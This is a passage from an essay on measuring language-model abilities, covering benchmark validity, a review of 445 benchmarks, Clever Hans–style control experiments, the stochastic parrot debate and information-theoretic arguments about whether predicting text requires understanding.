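Starting from a theory of human abilities is also risky. Reasoning and working memory may go together in people for biological reasons, whereas the nearest thing to working memory in a language model depends partly on engineering choices, such as how much text the model can take in at once. Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may end up looking different, but he starts from the human one because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense even if a technical paper defines it differently. The taxonomy in *From Isolated Tasks to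 Structured Capabilities* (2026) similarly begins with abilities that recur in psychology and neuroscience textbooks, including attention, memory and cognitive control, and then adapts them to language models. A common list would help benchmark makers use words consistently, but it would not settle how the abilities relate to one another in models.

Freiesleben's example of a mismatch is a model that scores extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. One such model doesn't refute the human theory, because a correlation describes how scores vary together across many models. In Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery, GPT-5 was stronger at on-the-spot reasoning than at working memory, but it beat GPT-4 on both. The human theory predicts that the two scores will tend to rise together in this way, although two models are far too few to test it.

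Finally, people may start from different networks. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence would convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Arguments about whether models reason can have the same problem. If one person takes reasoning to mean reaching correct conclusions on new problems and another takes it to mean following explicit steps, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same scores and both be right by their own definitions.

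### Two abilities in two formats

Correlations between test scores can support or undermine a benchmark's label. Suppose 100 models take four tests, two meant to measure mathematical reasoning and two meant to measure factual knowledge. For each ability, one test is multiple choice and the other requires the model to write its own answer. The correlations in the table are invented.

| Pair of tests | Example | If the tests measure ability | If they measure format |
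|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | Multiple-choice reasoning, written reasoning | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Different ability, same format | Multiple-choice reasoning, multiple-choice knowledge | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Different ability, different format | Multiple-choice reasoning, written knowledge | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the "ability" column, a model's score on one reasoning test predicts its score on the other well, despite the different format. Reasoning and knowledge scores correlate much less, even when the format is the same. This is the convergent and discriminant evidence that a valid test should produce. In the "format" column, a model's multiple-choice knowledge score predicts its multiple-choice reasoning score better than its written reasoning score does. The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" would then be misleading.

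A simple model shows how large the difference is. Suppose each score is the sum of four independent parts: something common to all four tests (G), the named ability (A), skill with the format (F) and a remainder peculiar to that test. Suppose also that each part has the same variance in every test, and that the four variances add up to 1. The correlation between two tests is then the total variance of the parts they share:

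same ability, different format = G + A

different ability, same format = G + F

different ability, different format = G

In the "ability" column, G is 0.30, A is 0.45 and F is 0.10, so the named ability accounts for 45% of the variation in scores and the format for 10%. In the "format" column, those two shares are swapped. A leaderboard for any one of the four tests could look the same in both cases. But if the "format" column were correct and a developer trained a model heavily on multiple-choice questions, its reasoning and knowledge scores would rise together on the multiple-choice tests, and an observer might mistake that for broad improvement.

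Whether a correlation of 0.40 between reasoning and knowledge is too high depends on the theory. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores (0.40 squared) must be irrelevant to creativity. Someone who expects the two abilities to overlap would not conclude this. The correlations also can't show whether the common part G is a general ability or a stand-in for model size.

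Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced this kind of comparison to psychology in 1959. Few benchmark makers deliberately build the same test in two formats, but Desai and colleagues found that a shared format matters more than a shared construct, which suggests that real benchmarks can resemble the "format" column. Science News also reports a study of 11 models in which reordering the answers in a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU could affect performance.

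### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers provide evidence of validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024, or 2020 to 2024 for the language conferences. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which narrowed the set to 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out papers that did not create a new benchmark or that needed material other than text and images. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522 papers and kept 445.

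One expert coded each paper by answering a fixed set of questions about the ability, the task, the scoring and the claims, and a second expert sorted the answers into standard categories. To check reliability, two reviewers independently coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers. The table shows the main results and how often the two reviewers of each paper agreed.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between reviewers |
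|---|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% | 54% |
| Uses a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition | 49% |
| Chooses questions at least partly for convenience | 39.3% | 38% |
| Compares models with statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% | Not given |
| Offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 54% |
| Makes claims that fit its definition | 96% | 93% |

The convenience sampling figure combines the 12.3% of papers that used only readily available material with the 27.0% that used it for some of their questions. The agreement figure beside it is the average overlap between the sampling methods that each pair of reviewers selected. A discrepancy adds to the uncertainty about the share of contested definitions. The main text gives 47.8%, but the counts in the appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, would make it about 53%.

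Reviewers agreed 68.1% of the time across all 30 categorical questions. Bean and colleagues calculated a kappa statistic, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by picking categories at random and 1 if they always agree. The average was 0.52, which they call moderate. For a yes-or-no question, this kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so it was only 0.07 on whether a paper defines its ability. Two reviewers who each said yes to 78% of papers without reading them would have agreed about 66% of the time, more often than the expert reviewers did on that question. The 78.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many benchmarks have a usable definition, though it may be better evidence that experts can't agree on what counts as one.

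Reviewers judged that benchmark makers' claims fitted the stated definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in 18. This is the most reliable result in the table and also the most favourable to the makers. If people read too much into benchmarks, the cause may be broad definitions, or what developers and journalists later say about the scores. The definitions are often broad, and reviewers classed the target as a general capability in 321 cases and as a specific application in only 118. They found 23 cases in which the makers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, though they considered another 119 benchmarks realistic already.

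The review stops at the end of 2024, so it doesn't cover the newer tests on which developers now compare their models. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it counts each paper equally, however widely its benchmark is used. In a check on 50 papers, the automatic screening wrongly discarded one of the nine it should have kept. The exact percentages describe conference papers up to 2024 and shouldn't be applied to the benchmarks of 2026, though none of these limits makes it likely that validity evidence is common.

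Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's makers did |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Named it, but did not separate reading comprehension from logic |
| Measure only that ability | Gave their own models a calculator, but did not build one into the test |
| Choose representative questions | Varied the questions, but included no reworded versions |
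| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | Avoided the problem by having people write new questions |
| Prepare for contamination | Kept no secret questions in reserve |
| Compare models statistically | Used a large test and repeated runs |
| Analyse the errors | Published no analysis |
| Justify the test's validity | Compared it with older mathematics sets, but said little about its link to logical reasoning |

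The advice on errors is the easiest to follow and among the most informative. A reasoning test is working as intended when a model fails it because its reasoning goes wrong, but if most failures come from answers in the wrong format, the score partly measures something other than reasoning.

### Methods from research on infants and animals

Researchers can use a checklist to remember to look for other explanations of a score, but they still have to work out which ones to look for. Melanie Mitchell recommends learning from psychologists who study babies and animals. Babies and animals can't explain how they solved a problem, and may have solved it in a way no adult would think of. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, treats AI systems as similarly unfamiliar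 minds.

Her cautionary tale is about Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time and name the composer of a piece of music. People suspected a trick, but Hans could perform without his trainer, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He had learned to stop tapping when he noticed tiny changes in the questioner's expression. The questioners did not know they were giving these signals, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried. Asking Hans more sums of the same kind would never have revealed this, because his answers were right. Pfungst had to think of another way Hans could be getting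 them right, then test him without it.

Mitchell sets out six principles for researchers. They should watch for their own tendency to attribute human qualities to other things. They should doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and test alternative explanations with control experiments. They should vary the questions to see whether the ability holds up, and investigate how the system reaches its answers. They should distinguish competence, having an ability, from performance, showing it on a particular test. They should also study failures and publish negative results.

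Control experiments can take a long time to settle a question. In a 2007 study, infants watched a circle with googly eyes struggle to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants later reached for the triangle, and the team concluded that babies prefer helpful characters. In 2012 a second team noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they changed which scenes included bouncing, infants preferred the character shown with the bouncing. The first team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

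That debate took 17 years, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Mitchell complains that people dismiss negative results about AI because the next model may do better. The pace makes it hard to settle what a particular model can do, but it is less of a problem for the methods, because researchers can run a good set of control questions on each new model as soon as it appears.

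Varying the test questions has already changed how one result is interpreted. In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one kind of problem, the string abc changes to abd and the solver must make the same change to pqrs. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models similar problems that reordered the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Those models are long out of date, so the result shows that the method is useful but not what current models can do.

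Because competence differs from performance, a benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young infants did not know that hidden objects still exist, because they did not search for them. Later researchers argued that infants know this but may forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements. Mitchell gives a parallel from 2024, when Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found small language models that gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences but did badly when asked to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. A researcher who relied on that task alone would have denied an ability the models had, so bad scores, like good ones, support only narrow claims.

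Mitchell also claims, more boldly, that benchmark performance rarely predicts a model's real-world abilities. She supports this with individual cases and reasons why scores might mislead, but these can't establish how often scores do mislead. Her argument in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition has wider support. Burnell and colleagues, who work at a leading AI company, also write that there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI.

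### The reply that imperfect tests have guided progress

Defenders of benchmarks can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still point to what flawed tests have made possible, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. A shared test lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions. In 2012 AlexNet's success on ImageNet persuaded much of the field to take up deep neural networks, and GLUE later helped show the strength of BERT, a language model from Google. The methods that did well on ImageNet also worked far beyond it, even though it never measured vision in general. Hardt's evidence that models often keep their ranking on new images suggests that benchmark results can hold beyond the original test.

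The history of measurement also offers some support, since it shows that a poor measure can be the starting point for a good one. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged heat by touch and accepted the mercury thermometer partly because its readings roughly agreed with what they felt. The thermometer then proved better than touch. Similarly, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and later came to trust the test over the teachers.

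But people had other reasons to trust the thermometer. Different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature, and the pressure of a gas rose in an almost straight line with the reading. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands when heated. Each of these findings added a relation to the network. Benchmarks have helped to produce better models, which is different from producing better measurements. Engineers learned from BERT's success on GLUE which design to build on, but not whether the model understood language or which of its abilities had improved.

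The reply also relies on the successes. Researchers soon forget methods that raised a score and did nothing else, so nobody knows how much effort went into them. Achievements outside the tests, such as the new mathematics that models have produced, are direct evidence of ability. But they would be evidence of it even if no benchmark existed, so they can't show that a particular benchmark measured that ability.

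Cronbach and Meehl discuss an example from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen in which coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test. The rise counts in favour of the test if their schoolwork improves too, and against it if they have only become better at taking tests. Developers now coach their AI models intensively, and one can't tell from the scores alone whether the coaching has improved the models' other work or only their test performance.

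## The view that predicting text is not understanding

Some critics think better tests can't settle whether language models understand, because a system that has only learned to predict text has no access to what the text means. The best-known argument for this view comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They wrote about BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller than today's models, but meant the argument to cover any system trained only to predict text, whatever its size.

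### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller call the observable part of language its form, which may be marks on a page, sounds or bytes. People use form for a purpose, such as passing on a fact or getting someone to open a window, and that purpose is the communicative intent. They define meaning as a relation M between the set of expressions, E, and the set of intents, I:

M ⊆ E × I

M is therefore a set of pairs (e, i), where a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Listeners rely partly on conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever the expression is used, and partly on the situation. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the sitter has to realise that the name stands for a pose with one hand inside the coat.

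On this view, intents concern things outside language, such as windows. A language model's training data contain expressions but neither windows nor intents. Nobody can learn how two sets of things are paired by seeing only one of them, so a language model can't learn meaning, and more text won't help.

Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on the premise that learning meaning requires seeing text paired with the intents behind it. This premise is less obvious than it looks, because people choose their words based on what they intend, so text contains evidence about intents. Bender and Koller themselves call a conversation a "projection" of them. Astronomers similarly work out what distant stars contain from their light, but they can do this only because chemists have heated the same elements on Earth and recorded the colours. Bender and Koller claim that a text-only learner never gets equivalent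 records linking text to intents.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) supports this view with a thought experiment. A and B, two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

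O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", a phrase B often used. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't offer anything useful. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

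Current chatbots give sensible answers to such pleas. One reason is that their training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas O had overheard only two people. Bender and Koller had already rejected the idea that more text would help, arguing that people keep thinking of new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But O might instead use what people write about ropes and sticks to learn general rules about how they behave. The thought experiment was supposed to settle whether text is enough for that, but Bender and Koller wrote the story on the assumption that it isn't.

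Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from recordings. Toddlers learn words better when an adult names what they are already looking at. These findings are good evidence about what children need, but weaker evidence about a learner that takes in far more language than any child hears.

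Similar arguments are much older than modern language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following rulebooks. The answers look fluent, but the person understands none of them. A common reply is that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebooks and still not understand Chinese. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, comparing it to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

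Searle assumes in his Chinese room argument that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so no conversation could prove him wrong. Bender and Koller predict that a text-only system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so a system that passed one would be evidence against their view.

### Text that contains clues to its own meaning

Bender and Koller made the same argument about programming languages. They imagined a model trained on all the Java code published on GitHub but never shown what a program does. They thought such a model couldn't run a program, because the code contains no information about how to execute it. Colleagues objected that published code includes tests, which specify what a piece of code should produce. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but they counted them as partial grounding and thought developers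 would have to equip the learner to recognise them.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) work out how much a system could learn from such clues. They imagine a system that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It succeeds if, after finitely many questions, it can represent each expression in a way that shows which others have the same value in every context.

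The system can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string with the same value. "2+6" and "5+3" get the same label because both equal 8.

If values can change with context, success may be impossible. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each language contains programs that check whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the system has asked about values of n up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. Its representations would be the same whether M is infinite or 1,001, although those two languages disagree about every n above 1,000. Asking about more values doesn't help, because a larger finite M would still fit all the answers.

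This proves that text with assertions can be insufficient. But someone who could run only finitely many of the programs would have the same difficulty, so the obstacle isn't specific to text. The standard is also strict, since the system must be right in every context. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 well-chosen questions reveal everything that matters about M. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

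At least for very simple languages, their positive result counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a text-only system couldn't even imitate understanding. It doesn't solve Harnad's problem, because a system could learn that "2+6" equals "8" without connecting either expression to eight apples.

### The stochastic parrot

The 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, gave this view its slogan. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a parrot repeats words without meaning anything by them. They wrote that a model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent" and draws on no picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking. One of their worries was that readers would be fooled because the text seems coherent.

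The phrase "stochastic parrot" later took on a stronger meaning. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, define the strong version as the claim that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, are enough to explain what models do. They reject this claim after testing models on invented languages, but they separate it from whatever the phrase meant in the 2021 paper. A model could use abstract rules and still have no intention to communicate, so refuting the strong version doesn't refute the claim about intent.

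However, the stronger reading of the phrase appears in Bender's own remarks, not only in those of its critics. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), she explained the metaphor by describing a model as "haphazardly fitting together what it's seen in training data". In a later lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

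Bender's comparison is wrong if taken literally, because a toy that answered at random would not score 95% on GSM8K, where the answer could be almost any number. Bender may have meant that a text predictor is trained to produce plausible text and is right only as a by-product. That is a fair description of pretraining, but reinforcement learning with checked answers rewards a model directly for being right.

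The writer Salvaggio (2026) defends a narrower version in a line-by-line reading of the 2021 passage. Salvaggio argues that a model's text reflects how people talk about the world rather than the state of the world. Giving a chatbot live train times makes it more useful but, on this view, changes little about meaning, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. Salvaggio has most trouble defending the passage's claim that the text reflects no model of the reader's mind, because developers use human feedback to fit a model's answers to an imagined reader.

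Some AI leaders have replied that people are stochastic parrots too, since everyone repeats phrases they have heard. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender answers that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate. Her answer is about why people speak, and it doesn't imply that their sentences will be more accurate than a model's.

### Whether a model's words refer to anything

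A philosophical reply accepts that models lack experience of the world but denies that their words need it to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Luke, a student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Some ants happen to trace the same sentence in sand.

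Luke has made a false statement about Peano, while the ants have stated nothing. His knowledge can't explain the difference, because his only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back, through a chain of earlier speakers, to Peano.

This is an externalist theory of reference, associated with the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "beech" still refers to beeches because they defer to people who can. Putnam also imagined a planet where a liquid that looks and behaves like water has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants' word "water" refers to their liquid, even if their beliefs about it match what English speakers believed about water before they knew its composition.

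A model's training text has a history of this kind too. If the model counts as a member of the linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, however little it has experienced. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it does count. They also point out that Bender and Koller attacked a different thesis, that a model could learn how words relate to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may have that relation whether or not the model has learned it. Its word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if it couldn't pick one out.

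The main objection is that referring requires an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism doesn't remove this requirement, since someone can intend to refer to a thing without knowing anything about its nature. Kripke himself held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require an implicit intention of the kind a young child has, and leave open whether models have one.

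*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression has in the language, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to convey by using it. An English sentence on a screen can have linguistic meaning even if nobody intended anything by it. Bender and Koller's definition of understanding concerns the reader, who has to recover someone else's intent. A model with no intent of its own might still do this well, for example by working out what a user wants from a badly worded request. The parrot slogan is about the model as a writer, so it doesn't rule out understanding of this kind.

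### Models trained on more than text

Bender and Koller restricted their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They allowed that a system might learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data represent what people intend. In one example, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs that are not linked to the text, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They thought it would fail because it had never seen which words go with which pictures.

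Developers now give models that connection by training them on images paired with text. They also reward models for code that runs correctly and for answers that people prefer. The 2020 argument, by its own terms, therefore doesn't apply to such models. A critic could argue that none of this is real grounding, as Salvaggio does about the timetable, because an image also reaches the model as a string of numbers. But a person's brain receives only nerve signals, so the critic would have to explain why an eye provides grounding and a camera doesn't. The critic could answer that people move around, act on things and share attention with others, and that training on captioned photographs involves none of that.

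Extra training data also makes the original argument harder to test. If a current model gives good advice about a catapult, nobody can tell from the answer whether text alone would have been enough. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that scepticism about future models "may be premature", since they knew of no definitive reason why such models could never understand language. They also didn't think it was obvious that the models could.

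### Models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a model is a new way for people to use what others have written and made, as they use print, libraries and internet search, and not an agent with a mind. They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense more information than anyone could handle into something usable, such as a price. A library holds people's words without understanding them, and the comparison suggests that a model could do the same.

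Comparing models to social technologies such as libraries and markets explains well why models trained on human text know something about almost every subject. The comparison is less convincing as an argument that models have no understanding, because a model could be a social technology and also understand. A university is a social technology for storing and passing on knowledge, and it is full of people who understand things. Models also now produce proofs that nobody has written before, which a library does not do. A defender of the comparison could reply that markets also produce information no trader had, and few people think a market has a mind.

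### What evidence could refute

In November 2026, after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) used the slogan as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. So many people took it as a serious insult to the models that he added a note about irony. The proof makes it hard to maintain that models only recombine surface patterns, but it has no bearing on whether they intend to communicate.

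Critics of the recent AI proofs have mostly raised a different objection, that the proofs leave human mathematicians without understanding. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that mass-produced proofs separate solving from understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of computer-checked proof until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves. A human could publish an equally unreadable proof, so this objection doesn't show that text prediction can't produce understanding.

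*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an online essay, attributes much of the confusion to the lack of a clear definition and argues that the critique fails on some interpretations but survives on others. These interpretations lead to different predictions.

| Version | Predicted behaviour | Can behaviour refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models only recombine surface patterns | They fail when familiar patterns point to the wrong answer | Yes |
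| Text alone can't connect words with the world | Text-only systems fail at tasks like the catapult | Yes, but only with a text-only system |
| Words mean nothing without an intention to communicate | None | No |
| Following rules for symbols is never understanding | None | No |

Bender and Koller's discussion of translation shows how easily someone can revise this view so that evidence can no longer refute it. In 2020 researchers were building translation systems from models trained on each language separately, without paired sentences. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested it would instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic could give the same answer about any task, and after enough of these answers the view would no longer imply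 that models would fail at anything.

A view that no behaviour could refute gives no reason to expect a model to fail, though it may still be true and philosophers can argue about it on other grounds. Someone who opposes using a model for medical advice because it "doesn't understand" is predicting that its advice will be bad, and that prediction needs evidence about the model's answers.

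## The view that predicting text well requires understanding

Bender and Koller argued from what training text leaves out, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, considered what it takes to predict that text well. In a March 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction could match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever replied that predicting well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He thought a good enough predictor could work out the human thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce the statistical patterns in text, and could then guess what a person wiser than anyone in its training data would say.

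In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make language models possible, accepted that chatbots just predict the next word, but said that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". He had prepared a riddle for GPT-4 in which the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, since painting those would waste resources. Hinton said it "definitely understands". But OpenAI had already given GPT-4 further training after it learned to predict text, so its answer can't show what prediction alone produces.

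In The New Yorker's 2023 profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Hinton answered people who think a model contains only scraps of other people's writing. He drew an analogy to a caterpillar, which turns to soup in its chrysalis before a butterfly grows from the soup. He also believes that people understand language in much the same way as these models. That is a separate claim, because good prediction could require understanding even if models and brains understand in different ways. R&D World reports that he introduced a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean.

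In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) objected that he often works like a chatbot himself in research meetings, saying the sort of thing that usually comes next. If people can hold a conversation this way, a fitting reply doesn't require much understanding. But Hinton's claim is that being "really good" at prediction requires understanding, and most people in a meeting don't need to predict that well.

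### What better prediction rewards

The training loss gives "really good" an exact meaning. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, and it equals the space a compression program would need to store the text using the model's probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that the source of the text produces token x next, given the text so far, and let Q(x) be the model's probability for it. Since −log Q equals −log P plus log(P/Q), the average loss splits into two parts:

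−Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) + Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

The first sum after the equals sign is the entropy of the source, the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the source's probabilities exactly. The last sum is the divergence of the model from the source, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) notes that the entropy doesn't depend on the model, so reducing the next-token loss is the same as reducing the divergence.

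Suppose that every document is a long record of flips of a single coin. Half the documents come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time, and no document mentions which coin it came from. Across all documents, half the flips are heads. A model that knows only this gives heads a probability of 0.5 every time, and its loss is 1 bit per flip. For a predictor that knew the coin, the loss would be

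−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

The difference, 0.531 bits per flip, is the reward for representing the hidden cause.

The model isn't told which coin is being flipped, but it can infer this from earlier flips. After one head, the probability that the coin is the one that favours heads is 0.9, so the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. As the flips accumulate, the model's predictions approach those of someone who knows which coin it is. Not knowing the coin at the start adds at most 1 bit to the total loss, which is the information needed to identify one of two equally likely coins. Over 100 flips, a model that infers the coin has a total loss of about 48 bits, compared with 100 for a model that doesn't.

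Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every source that a computer could simulate. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) describes Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which averages the predictions of all the programs that could have produced the text so far, giving shorter programs more weight. However long the text becomes, the predictor's total loss is at most a fixed amount higher than that of a predictor given the true source. In this ideal case, Sutskever is right that prediction amounts to working out what produced the text. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the text.

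Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a result for systems that represent some hidden causes but not others. Let W be the hidden state of the world, C the text so far, Y the next token and X the system's internal record of W, which may treat several states as the same. The lowest loss the system can reach is

H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

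H is the entropy that remains when the hidden state is known. I is the information about the next token that the system loses by treating different states as the same. At the first flip in a document, the system has no earlier flips to go on, so it loses exactly the 0.531 bits calculated above if it treats the two coins as one. I is zero only if the system never merges states that lead to different next-token probabilities somewhere in the training text.

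This also limits what a model can learn from any amount of text. Suppose some of the coins are copper and some are silver, but the metal has no effect on the flips and no document mentions it. A model could reach the lowest possible loss without representing the metal. Dalla Riva points out that someone with access to more than text might still detect such differences. How much this matters for ordinary language depends on how much of what people notice affects what they write.

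### How far rules of thumb can go

The prediction argument is weaker for real models, which never reach the lowest possible loss. In the coin example, a predictor can get most of the reward by using only a few recent flips.

| What the predictor uses | Average loss per flip (bits) | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency of heads | 1.000 | 0% |
| Last flip | 0.680 | 60% |
| Last two flips | 0.589 | 77% |
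| Last three flips | 0.529 | 89% |
| The coin itself | 0.469 | 100% |

The rule in the second row simply assigns probability 0.82 to the last outcome repeating. It doesn't represent a coin, and it gets 60% of the reward.

Most hidden causes also affect far fewer tokens than the coin does. If the coin mattered for only one token in 10,000, representing it would gain an average of about 0.00005 bits per token, and the "same again" rule would already capture all but 0.00002 of that. Dalla Riva's analysis predicts that a model under pressure to keep its internal representations simple will lose distinctions with such small gains first. Some of these distinctions may matter a great deal outside the training text. An interaction between two drugs, for example, might rarely affect the wording of a document but could kill a patient.

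A model can still learn a distinction that barely lowers its average loss. Over ten trillion training tokens, a reduction of 0.00005 bits per token adds up to about 500 million bits. The reduction is also concentrated on the tokens where the coin matters, at half a bit each. But a developer who saw only the average loss could hardly tell whether a model had learned the distinction, so low loss is compatible with understanding but doesn't guarantee it.

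High loss doesn't rule out understanding, either. Chedid divides a model's excess loss into information missing from its internal representation and errors in turning that representation into probabilities. A model's internal representation could therefore identify the coin correctly even if its predictions were poor.

The training set is also only a sample from the source of the text, and a model gets the lowest loss on that sample by reproducing its frequencies, including accidental ones. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) studied models that had to combine facts. In every run, models trained on all the next tokens ended with lower accuracy on questions unlike the training data than models trained only on the answers.

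BERT is a well-known case of a model succeeding with a rule of thumb. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test in which each question gives an argument and two statements. The argument in one question is that felons should be allowed to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose the rights of a citizen for life. The model must choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did nearly as well as people. Then researchers found that words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT's accuracy fell to roughly chance.

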